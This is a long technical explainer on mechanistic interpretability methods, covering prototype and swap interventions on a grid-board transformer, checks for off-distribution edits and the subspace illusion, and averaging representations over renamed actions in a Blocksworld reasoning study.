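In four runs with different networks and datasets, the composite still formed with the right prototypes but not with the wrong ones. The paper shows the accuracies only as histograms, without stating numbers. As with the earlier composite probes, only accuracy above roughly 50% suggests that the network combined several parts, since guessing would give 20%.

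### What the wrong prototypes rule out

First, the control rules out the possibility that the network produces "person" from any smooth, averaged input. Wrong prototypes are averages too, and they also make all the squares of a part identical.

Comparing right and wrong prototypes also helps check whether leaked information explains the result. On the smaller board, the experiment edits 27 of 64 embeddings and leaves 37 unchanged, including those of the hidden squares, which may have received information about the visible tokens during the first attention step. If that information were enough to produce "person", it would do so whichever prototypes the experimenter put in the visible squares.

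The table shows the expected results of these and three other replacements. It splits the flat hypothesis in two because prototypes keep an object's token counts. One flat network relies on which token is on which square, and the other only counts tokens.

| Replacement for the visible object tokens | Hierarchical | Flat, needs the token on each square | Flat, uses token counts | Leak through unedited squares |
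|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right prototypes | "person" | no composite | "person" | "person" |
| Wrong prototypes, chosen at random | not "person" | no composite | not "person" | "person" |
| Wrong prototypes that together make up another composite | the other composite | no composite | the other composite | "person" |
| The same average over all objects in every square | no composite | no composite | no composite | "person" |
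| Random vectors | no composite | no composite | no composite | uncertain |

Ferry and colleagues report the first two rows. Their result with the right prototypes is evidence against a flat network that needs the token on each square, and their result with the wrong prototypes is evidence against a leak. The hierarchical network and the token-counting network behave identically in every row, so no choice of prototype can tell them apart as long as the objects have different token counts.

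A grand average over the tokens of all ten objects would test for leaks better than wrong prototypes do. Wrong prototypes supply misleading evidence, which might outweigh a weak leak that still contributes when the prototypes are right. The grand average favours no object. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, replacing an activation with a mean deletes whatever varies across the averaged inputs, which here includes the object's identity. If the probe then identified the composite more than 20% of the time, something must have leaked.

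Random vectors are less useful because, as the same paper warns, zeros and random noise can take a model far from its usual activations. "Person" might then fail to form because the attention step no longer works properly, and that failure could also hide a leak.

The choice of wrong prototypes also matters. If a composite has four different parts, three of the nine possible wrong objects for any square of the torso are other parts of the same person. If the experimenter picks a wrong object independently for each of the three visible parts, at least one replacement will belong to the original composite in about 70% of cases, and a network that ignores where parts are might recognise the person from it. A stricter control would use only the six objects that don't occur in the composite. Ferry and colleagues don't specify how they chose theirs.

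The right prototypes raise a similar concern, because some parts occur in only one composite. If the face occurs only in "person", a face prototype computed from boards with composites could already include information about "person". This is unlikely, because no probe could reliably decode the composite from visible tokens. Computing the prototypes from boards with a single root object would rule it out.

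Instead of averaging, an experimenter could fill each square of the torso with the embedding of a random torso token from another board. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of resampling as probably the most principled replacement, since each value occurs naturally in the network. Causal scrubbing, summarised in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), resamples activations from inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. Under the hierarchical hypothesis, all torso tokens are equivalent at this stage, so "person" should survive. But random torso tokens have the torso's token counts on average, so resampling doesn't remove the counts either.

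### Turning one composite into another

Many kinds of damage could prevent "person" from forming, so a stricter test is whether substituting the prototypes of another composite's parts produces that composite. Suppose composite A has parts (a, b, c, d), composite B has parts (e, f, g, h), and part a is hidden. If the experimenter replaces b, c and d with the prototypes of f, g and h, the probe should identify B, and the network should fill the gap with the tokens of e.

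In Geiger and colleagues' theory, an experiment that only disables something corresponds to a causal model with a single binary variable between input and output. It can show that the output depends on the edited embeddings, but not which values they can take or what each value does. A test that turns A into B checks those values one by one. Five composites and four possible gaps give 80 such predictions (5 × 4 × 4), and a broken network would be unlikely to fulfil any of them by accident. Ferry and colleagues don't report this test.

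*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) applied this stricter criterion to language models. Its prompts refer to a concept only indirectly. For example, a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light requires the model to infer that the object is a black hole before it answers "event horizon". Replacing the representation of one such concept with that of another shifted the models' answers towards those associated with the replacement.

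As the table shows, turning A into B would not settle the question of token counts, because the prototypes of f, g and h carry their own counts. It would mainly increase confidence that the edited network is computing a composite in the normal way.

### Keeping the tokens and changing the parts

The necessity test is the opposite of the sufficiency test. Ferry and colleagues changed the part concepts in the visible squares at the same early stage and tried to leave the tokens intact. They used their one-dimensional edits, which exchange an embedding's coordinate along the direction that separates two objects.

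They first checked the edits with two probes trained on unedited embeddings. After the edits, the probe for the part failed, but the probe for the token remained accurate. They then let the second attention step run and applied the composite probe. Its accuracy was low in all four runs, so "person" had not formed even though every visible square still encoded its own token.

This is the strongest evidence against the flat hypothesis, because a network that computed "person" directly from the tokens in the visible squares would still have had all the information it needed.

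The edits replaced the part with a different one instead of deleting it, so if the network used both parts and tokens, the false parts might have outweighed the correct tokens. The failure therefore shows that "person" depends on the parts, but not that the tokens contribute nothing. The sufficiency test partly makes up for this, since "person" survived when no visible square encoded its own token.

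The other weakness is that the two probes check only two features. The edits might also have changed something else that the attention step needs, such as a token's place within its object. Making edits of the same size in random directions would test for such damage. Ferry and colleagues describe this control for a later experiment, where the random edits had little effect, but not for this one.

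Larger models trained on artificial grammars also seem to build wholes from parts. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes how Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of up to 729 tokens. The grammars allowed more than 10⁸⁰ sequences, too many to memorise. Some attention heads learned to attend to phrase boundaries and gather information from the smaller units to form the symbol for the larger one. Linear probes could recover these symbols from the final layers. Attention patterns and probes are weaker evidence than replacing the parts, but the grammars' trees are much deeper than the two levels on the boards.

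### Could the parts still be token counts?

The necessity test partly answers the objection about token histograms. The counts of a composite's 27 visible tokens almost always distinguish it from the other four composites. A flat network could therefore add up the tokens across the visible squares in the second attention step and recognise "person" from the totals. The edits left those tokens readable, so such a network should still have succeeded.

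But the counting might have happened earlier. After the first attention step, the embedding of each square of the face may contain both its own token and the counts for the whole face. The direction that separates "face" from "wheel" might then be only the difference between their counts. Moving an embedding along it would replace the face's counts with the wheel's without changing the output of a probe for the square's own token. "Person" would then fail to form, which is what happened.

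Such a network would still compute within each part first and then across parts. This order fits the hierarchical hypothesis, but the network's version of "face" would depend on token identity. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the composite depends on something computed for each part, but much weaker evidence about whether that something is an abstract concept or a summary of the part's tokens.

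A direct test could use two parts with equal token counts, such as a face and a mask, and two composites that differ only in which of these parts they contain. The experimenter could then replace the face's prototype with the mask's. If the probe's output switched from one composite to the other, token counts couldn't explain the change.

### Does the network use the composite?

The tests so far used a probe to read "person" from the network, but a network might represent a concept without using it. Ferry and colleagues therefore also swapped composites. They again hid one part of composite A, then replaced the values of the units that best encoded A with values from a prototype of composite B, in all the hidden squares at once. If the hidden part was a, the upper-left part of A, a network that uses the concept should now fill the gap with tokens of e, the upper-left part of B.

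Ferry and colleagues tried this swap at 12 stages and compared it with swapping random units. It worked at the output of the second attention step, where the composite first becomes readable. At later stages it had little or no effect, although probes could still identify the composite. They conclude that the network uses the composite only briefly.

That conclusion may be too strong for the stage immediately after. The network adds the attention output to the existing embedding, so changing the output has the same effect on everything downstream as making the same change to the sum. If the swap failed at that stage, the reason must be the choice of units or replacement values, since the network had not yet done anything with the composite. A loss of effect after the MLP is better evidence that the network has transformed the composite.

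The swap also gives evidence about whether the network uses location. The prototype of B should not specify which of its four parts is missing, so the network has to combine B with the location of the gap in the composite to produce e rather than f, g or h. This holds only if the prototype averages over boards with different parts of B hidden. If every board in the average was missing e, the prototype might contain e itself. Ferry and colleagues say only that the values came from a prototype of B.

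### From the whole back to its parts

Filling in a missing face requires the reverse of building a person from its parts. Ferry and colleagues propose that the network first uses "person" and the location of the gap to determine "face", then uses "face" and each square's position within the face to determine the tokens.

Similar two-way schemes exist for sentences. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) discusses a proof by Zhao and colleagues (2023) that models like BERT can approximate a parsing algorithm with an upward phase, from words to phrases, and a downward phase back to words. It also cites a 2026 result by Zhou and colleagues that, for trees whose shape never changes, the upward phase is enough and the downward phase collapses into a single final layer. The boards also have a fixed shape, so their network could produce a token directly from "person" and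 a square's place in the whole figure, without first computing "face".

To test the proposal, Ferry and colleagues edited the hidden squares at the output of the second attention step. They used one-dimensional edits to remove either the composite or the part, then measured how accurately probes could identify the part at later stages. Both edits drastically reduced the probes' accuracy, while edits in random directions reduced it little or not at all. In two of the four runs, removing the composite lowered accuracy more than removing the part itself. In the other two, the effects were comparable.

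The edits didn't separate the two concepts cleanly. Ferry and colleagues found it easier to change the part without affecting the composite than the reverse. This is unsurprising because the labels overlap. The hidden part always belongs to the composite, and many parts occur in only one or two composites. An edit aimed at "person" may therefore also have removed some of "face".

This overlap does not fully explain the two runs where removing the composite did more damage, because accidental damage to the part should be smaller than damage from an edit aimed at it. These runs therefore support the idea that the network derives the part from the composite. In the other two runs, the overlap might explain the whole effect.

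Removing the early trace of "face" did considerable harm in every run. If the network derived "face" entirely from "person" at a later stage, the removal should have done little harm as long as "person" remained. The network may have already worked out much of the hidden part during the second attention step, perhaps directly from the visible parts. The evidence that the network unpacks the whole into its parts is therefore weaker than the evidence that it builds the whole from them.

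Ferry and colleagues could not test whether the composite is sufficient here, because unpacking it requires other information. If they had replaced the embeddings of all nine hidden squares with the prototype of "person", averaging would have removed each square's place within the missing part, and probably also which part was missing. The network can look up a square's place on the board in its separate table of positions, but a composite can appear in several places on the board, so this does not give the square's place within the missing part. A failure would therefore not have shown that the composite is insufficient.

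Separate prototypes for each combination of composite and gap would keep more of this information. However, each of the 20 combinations determines the hidden part, so its prototype might already contain the answer. An experimenter could instead estimate one vector for the composite and another for the gap, each averaged over all values of the other, and add them. If the network then produced the correct part, it must have computed that part from the two vectors. This test requires the network to encode composite and gap independently enough for the sum to represent their combination.

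### Arrangement or only a set of parts

The prototype tests don't show whether "person" depends on how its parts are arranged. The network still has the table of positions after the edit, but may not need that table to recognise the composite. If each composite consists of four different root objects out of ten, there are 210 possible sets of parts. In about 95% of datasets, the five composites will all have different sets, so a network can recognise each one from its parts alone.

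Even filling the gap might not require information about how the parts are arranged. If the network represents a person as a face, a torso and two legs, and every part except the face is visible, it can identify the missing part by elimination. Of these experiments, only the composite swaps suggest that this information is needed, since none of B's parts is visible and the network has to select among all four.

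An average of the parts discards information about their arrangement that a concept may need, though it would be enough for a network that ignores arrangement. Gong and colleagues point out that "black hole" and "hole black" have the same mean word vector. In one test, they split words into two fragments, such as "air" and "port", and tried to find the original word's vector among 500 candidates. The mean of the two fragments' vectors was closest to the right one in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. When the model processed the fragments in order, the resulting vector was closest to the right one in at least 98% of cases.

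McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test for arrangement directly. They replace a network's entire encoding of an input with one built from the formula

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for an element, such as a letter, and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as "first from the left". The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the element to its role. W and b turn the result into a vector of the right size. McCoy and colleagues fit all these vectors to the network's own encodings, then check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

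For comparison, McCoy and colleagues give every element the same role r, so the sum becomes (Σᵢ fᵢ) ⊗ r, which depends only on which elements are present. In networks trained to reverse lists of letters, encodings whose roles marked each letter's position from both ends produced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time, while encodings with a single shared role did poorly. But the single role worked well in networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order. That task doesn't depend on the original order, and the networks apparently didn't keep it.

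The same may be true of composites on the boards. The parts alone nearly always identify the composite, so training does little to make the network's representation of "person" depend on how the parts are arranged.

McCoy and colleagues also moved elements between roles. In the language model GPT-OSS-20b, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should then respond as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change sentences to the present tense, such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives. Editing only the embedding of the moved word was much less effective, although it was usually enough for replacing one word with another, so information about a word's role was apparently spread over more tokens than information about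 its identity.

Prototypes would make a similar test easy on the boards. The experimenter could put the torso's prototype in the squares of a leg and the leg's prototype in the squares of the torso, then apply the composite probe. If the probe still detected "person", the network would be treating a person as a set of parts. If it didn't, the concept would depend on their arrangement, or the network might be unable to handle a combination it had never seen.

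To avoid that ambiguity, training would have to include composites with the same four parts in different places, as in the image pairs of Doshi and colleagues, which rearrange the same patches into two different objects. Four parts can fill the two-by-two grid in 24 ways, enough for five composites with identical parts and token counts. A network that ignored arrangement could then identify them with at most 20% accuracy. Swapping two prototypes could also turn one familiar composite into another, so the experimenter could predict which one the probe should find.

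## Checking that an edited network still computes as it did

To draw conclusions about the unedited network from a prototype experiment, we have to assume that the network processes the edited embeddings as it processes normal ones. But training shaped its response only to embeddings that real inputs produce. An average of many embeddings, or a splice of two, may be unlike any of these, and the network's response may then depend on a pathway it doesn't normally use.

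### Averages and splices on a circle

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and length 1, so that all embeddings lie on a circle. If the face's eye token is at (1, 0) and its mouth token at (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). This point lies inside the circle and has a length (norm) of only 0.71. In general, if m is the average of embeddings h,

‖m‖² = mean of ‖h‖² − mean of ‖h − m‖²

so the more the embeddings vary, the shorter their average. Points spread evenly around the whole circle average to its centre, which has length 0.

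Splicing can have the opposite effect. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which both have length 1, gives (1, 1), with length 1.41. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some such swaps between points in a filled disc produce a point outside it. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this. Ferry and colleagues made splices of this kind when they exchanged the top n units of two embeddings.

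Stretching the average back to length 1 can activate units in the next layer that neither token activates. Suppose a unit outputs x + y − 1.2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their average (0.5, 0.5) all have x + y = 1, so the unit outputs 0. The stretched average is about (0.71, 0.71), where x + y is about 1.41, so the unit outputs about 0.21. If no real board produces an embedding near that point, this activity results only from the edit.

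The networks on the boards already do something similar, because they rescale embeddings before each step. But they add the step's output to the original embedding, not the rescaled one, so a prototype that is too short counts for less in the sum than a natural embedding would.

### Edits that activate silent units

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit gives the expected output for the wrong reason. The class A embeddings are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B embeddings are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three hidden units take the embedding as input, and a positive total means class A. The third unit is inactive for all four embeddings.

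To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both B embeddings now get a positive total, as if the edit had worked, but the first one's total comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural embedding activates.

A prototype can also fail in the same network. The average of the two A embeddings is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Each natural A embedding pushes a different unit over its threshold, but the average only equals both thresholds. A network may therefore still use a concept even if the prototype fails to produce the expected result.

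An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited embedding gives class A when a separate context input is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives a third class, C, which the unedited network gives only at higher context values. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

To find out how common such departures are, Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between edited and natural embeddings in language models. This is the average distance that points in one set have to move to turn it into the other. For all three editing methods they tested, including adding a difference of averages, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural embeddings. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since the edited embeddings may differ in directions that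 don't affect later layers.

They also tried to prevent the problem by training edits to stay close to natural embeddings. On an artificial task with ten classes, this reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Edits with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes absent from their training. However, the training target is itself an average of natural embeddings with the intended features. A prototype is perfectly natural by that standard, so we can't use the method to determine whether prototypes are safe to use.

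### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how exchanging values along a single direction can activate a silent pathway. This requires two other directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but does not affect the output. The value along the dormant direction could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. As in the earlier example with two numbers, an edit along the diagonal between these directions changes the output, although an edit along either one alone would not.

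Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit does not affect the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third normally carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1, and the experimenter replaces the hidden values' coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the coordinate from a run in which x was 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The edit seems to have found where the network stores x, even though the unit that normally carries x still holds 1.

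Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Their sentences mention Mary and John and stop just before naming the person to whom John gives something, so the model should continue with "Mary". They trained one direction inside an MLP, and another in the embedding after the same block, to encode which name came first. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

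| What they exchanged | Inside the MLP | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All values | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and exchanging all the values there slightly strengthened the correct answer. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect apparently has little to do with what the MLP learned. They recommend editing the embedding instead, because all information at that position must pass through it. Ferry and colleagues edited embeddings and the outputs added to them, not the values inside an MLP, so their experiments are less exposed to this problem.

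Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test from the table's second row to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an exchange along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

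That calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the exchange gives the full 5, but so does what remains of the illusory direction, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their example is artificial because rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one, so their argument has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2.

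Wu and colleagues object that the exchange inside the MLP flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They add that the preference measure can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both sides expect such directions to be common, but Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about the network's geometry rather than as errors.

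The comparison with exchanging all values is clearer evidence that the MLP normally contributes little, because that exchange involves no learned direction.

 

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of exchanging each learned direction with the effect of exchanging the whole embedding at the same place. If exchanging the direction has an effect but exchanging the whole embedding does not, the direction is not evidence that the network uses that place. In one of their examples, exchanging a learned direction at the word "cherished" in a film review had 86% of the effect of changing the entire input, while exchanging the whole embedding had about 10%. Holding the later attention weights at their normal values removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the edit had worked mostly by changing where the model attended.

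The comparison measures only the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. In the copying network, exchanging all three hidden values gives 5, the same result as the illusory direction.

### Maps that are too flexible

Averages and single directions are simple edits, but an experimenter could instead train a non-linear map that converts embeddings into new coordinates, exchange some of those coordinates and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that such a map can match a network to any algorithm, and two assumptions in the proof explain why. The first is that different inputs always give different embeddings, so an embedding contains everything needed to run the algorithm. The second is that every possible output has an embedding that produces it, so the map can compute the algorithm's answer and choose an embedding that makes the network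 output it. The experimenter would then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

The paper's experiments used a task like the one with Mary and John. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match throughout training and even before it began. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which analyses what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, accepts the proof's conclusion.

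The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that an experimenter could learn one from limited data and have it work on new inputs. It also doesn't undermine the experiments on the boards, because the averages and linear directions they use are far less flexible. But it is a reason not to respond to a failed prototype test by trying more and more flexible edits until one succeeds.

### Quantities that a network represents but does not pass on

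Even when an edit is safe, the experimenter has to ask what information travels along the edited route. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied this with a task whose possible intermediate steps are known exactly. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

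where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1. Three separately trained ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data.

The formula suggests that a network might compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes found all of these quantities. An R² score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

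| Quantity | Where probes read it best | Probe score | Score from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | token for D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | token for D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / Bᴰ, rounded down | token for D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | output position | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes could also decode the intermediate quantities from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. High probe scores were therefore weak evidence that the trained networks had learned to compute these quantities.

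Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions receive from the token for D by replacing only the keys and values that pass between them with those from a second run, the donor. If this route carried N / Bᴰ, a donor with a different N should change the answer. Donors with a different N or a different B never changed it. When only D differed, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the digit position but none of the three intermediate quantities that probes found at the token for D.

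A search for the most important attention connections gave a similar result. N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, and about a fifth of the connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the networks may still compute some of the intermediate quantities there.

The same method would also work on the boards with fuzzy objects. An experimenter could take keys and values from a donor board on which the face has closed eyes instead of open ones, and use them to replace only what the hidden squares receive from the face's visible squares. If the hidden squares receive a representation of "face" that doesn't depend on its tokens, the network should still form "person" as before. Unlike those of a prototype, the donor's keys and values come from a real board.

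### Checks and signs of failure

These problems suggest several checks for an experiment with prototypes or swaps.

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Rescale edited embeddings to the average length of natural ones | The result changes, so it depends partly on length |
| Compare their distance from natural embeddings with the distance between two natural samples | The edited embeddings are much further away |
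| Read the network's output as well as the probe | The probe detects "person", but the network fills the gap with the wrong tokens |
| Make random edits of the same size | They have a similar effect, so the result may only reflect damage |
| Compute prototypes after shuffling the object labels, and match the size of the edit | "Person" still forms, so it doesn't depend on the parts |
| Exchange the whole embedding at the same place | It has little effect, although the smaller edit has a large one |
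| Repeat the experiment on an untrained network | The edit works equally well, so the method may be creating the effect |
| Repeat it on several trained networks | The effect appears in only some of them |

A prototype's distance from natural embeddings can be misleading. The average squared distance between two independent embeddings of an object is twice their average squared distance from the object's mean. A prototype can therefore be closer to natural embeddings than they are to each other, even if the network never produces embeddings in that region. Checking the prototype's length as well would catch the average of two tokens on the circle, which is close to both but too short.

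Random edits may be a weak control, because natural embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and later steps may ignore most random directions. A stricter control would use the difference between two natural embeddings of the same object, scaled to the size of the original edit. If this edit changes "person" as much as replacing the face does, the effect isn't specific to the object.

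After a prototype replacement, the network's output may also be wrong even if the composite "person" formed normally, because the third attention step still reads the edited squares. A correct output is therefore stronger evidence about whether the composite formed than a wrong one.

Testing networks from several training runs matters because the size of an effect can vary considerably between networks that perform equally well. When Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values at a single layer, two of their three networks gave the donor's answer about 80% of the time, but the third gave it 43% of the time. Replacing them at every layer gave nearly the same result in all three, so the networks relied on the same information but received it at different layers.

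## Replacing words with averages over names and languages

Averaging an object's tokens on the boards preserves its token counts, because the object has the same tokens every time. With words, an experimenter can instead give a concept a new name, or use its name in another language, and average over names that have little in common except what they stand for. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) did this with the actions in a puzzle, and *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) did it with everyday nouns in several languages.

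### A puzzle with renamed actions

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied QwQ-32B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They gave it Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle. The prompt describes a starting arrangement of four blocks and a goal arrangement, and the model has to get from one to the other using four actions: pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it.

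In a variant called Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and the terms that describe the state of the blocks. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The prompt still states all the rules, such as what must be true of an object before the model can "attack" it. Kharlapenko and colleagues used 300 puzzles and 15 sets of replacement words, which they call namings.

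QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles with normal words but only about a third with the first naming. Its average chain of reasoning grew from about 3,600 tokens to 16,000. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without this training, fell from 38% to zero.

QwQ-32B's accuracy depended heavily on which words were used for the actions. It solved 5% of the puzzles when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", but 48% when they were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". Words that are already related in meaning are apparently harder to reinterpret.

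One naming used random strings of letters, and the model solved 65% of the puzzles with it. In its reasoning, the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the normal actions. This would spoil the experiment, since the model's representations could then agree across namings only because it had translated them all into the same English words. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore excluded this naming. They did not see the model recognize Blocksworld with the others.

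Experimenters may find it harder to keep newer models from recognizing a familiar task after its names are replaced. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 planning tasks, first with normal names and then with random strings. The number solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5. With random strings, Gemini still consistently identified Blocksworld in its reasoning from the structure alone.

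### Averaging over namings

To represent an action at some point in the reasoning, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its word over a stretch of 100 tokens and over many puzzles. If r(a, N) is this average for action a in naming N, they then computed

r̃(a, N) = r(a, N) − ¼ Σ r(a′, N), summed over the four actions a′

r̄(a) = (1/14) Σ r̃(a, N), summed over the 14 remaining namings N

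The first step, centring, removes whatever the four words of a naming share, such as an association with gardening. The second step takes the cross-naming average, which should keep what "attack", "plant" and "whisper" have in common when they all mean "pick up". In the decomposition of embeddings into concept, token and other terms, averaging over 14 unrelated words would shrink the token term to about a quarter of its size (1/√14).

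Some of the words still relate to the actions they name, though. Those for "stack" include "weave", "entangle" and "interweave", and those for "unstack" include "unmask", "liberate" and "unravel", so the averages may retain some of the ordinary meaning of joining and separating. Rotating the words among the actions would prevent this. If "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" were each used once for every action across four namings, the token terms would cancel.

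### How the embeddings change during the reasoning

The embeddings of the same action under different namings became more similar as the reasoning went on, until about 7,000 tokens. Around then, the model typically moved from examining single actions to trying out sequences of them. Leftover word meanings can't easily explain the increase in similarity, since the words stay the same throughout.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also compared each naming with the cross-naming averages. Similarity between matching actions grew, while similarity between different actions became increasingly negative. They take the negative values as a sign that the model learns to tell the actions apart, but only the growth between matching actions is informative, because centring would produce the negative values anyway. The four centred vectors of a naming add up to zero, so their dot products with any other vector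 do too. If the average for "stack" has a dot product of 0.6 with the vector for "stack" in some naming, its dot products with the other three must add up to −0.6.

The embeddings of QwQ-32B's base model changed similarly, though slightly more slowly, when it processed the same chains of reasoning. Embeddings can therefore adapt this way without training on reasoning. Such training may help mainly because it leads the model to write enough text for the adaptation to happen.

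Growing similarity doesn't show that the model uses the new representations. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) repeated an experiment by Park and colleagues, whose method the Blocksworld study extends. A model reads a long sequence of unrelated words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, with one word for each square. Its embeddings gradually come to mirror the grid, with words on neighbouring squares close together. Lepori and colleagues then gave the model examples of a rule such as "two squares down" and asked it to apply the rule to another word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but made poor use of the grid in their own embeddings.

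Models can also predict the next word of such a walk without using the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that it is enough to predict word B after word A if B followed A earlier. Disabling the attention heads that carry out this rule made the predictions substantially worse. So in Blocksworld too, the evidence that the model uses its adapted embeddings has to come from interventions.

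### Adding the averages early in the reasoning

The first intervention gave the model late representations at an early stage. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from the 7,000-token mark of correctly solved puzzles and mixed them into the embeddings of the action and state words between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of other puzzles:

h′ = ⅔ h + ⅓ v

They then rescaled h′ to the length of h, so a change in length can't explain the results. The vector v was either the centred vector from the same naming or the cross-naming average. The table shows the mean change in accuracy over 14 namings, in percentage points, with the standard error.

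| Layer | Vector from the same naming | Cross-naming average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 ± 0.84 | +1.79 ± 0.97 |
| 30 | +0.64 ± 1.29 | +1.36 ± 1.20 |
| 40 | +0.57 ± 0.92 | +1.43 ± 0.64 |
| 50 | +0.36 ± 1.01 | +0.93 ± 0.61 |

Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by 0.36 points at layer 20. In the first ten layers, however, even random vectors improved accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise in these layers disrupts the words' misleading everyday meanings.

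These effects are small. Both results at layer 20 and the cross-naming result at layer 40 were significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests, with p-values between 0.021 and 0.044. None would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. For the first naming, the cross-naming average raised accuracy by as much as 11 points, but this is the result at the best of four layers, and choosing the best layer separately for each naming exaggerates the gain.

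The cross-naming average did better than the vector from the same naming at every layer in the table. This fits the idea that the shared part of the representation is the useful part, but an average over 14 namings also draws on more text, so it contains less noise. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by computing both vectors from the same number of puzzles. Leaving the naming under test out of the cross-naming average would also help, because any gain would then have to come from other words.

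As with the boards, random vectors matched only in length are a weak control. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which copies embeddings between separately trained language models, uses a stricter control, drawing random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural embeddings.

### Right and shuffled replacements

A second experiment is the counterpart of the right and wrong prototypes on the boards. Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the action and state words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, in every layer up to a chosen one. The replacement for action a was

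r_symbolic(a) = r_mean + s · r̄(a)

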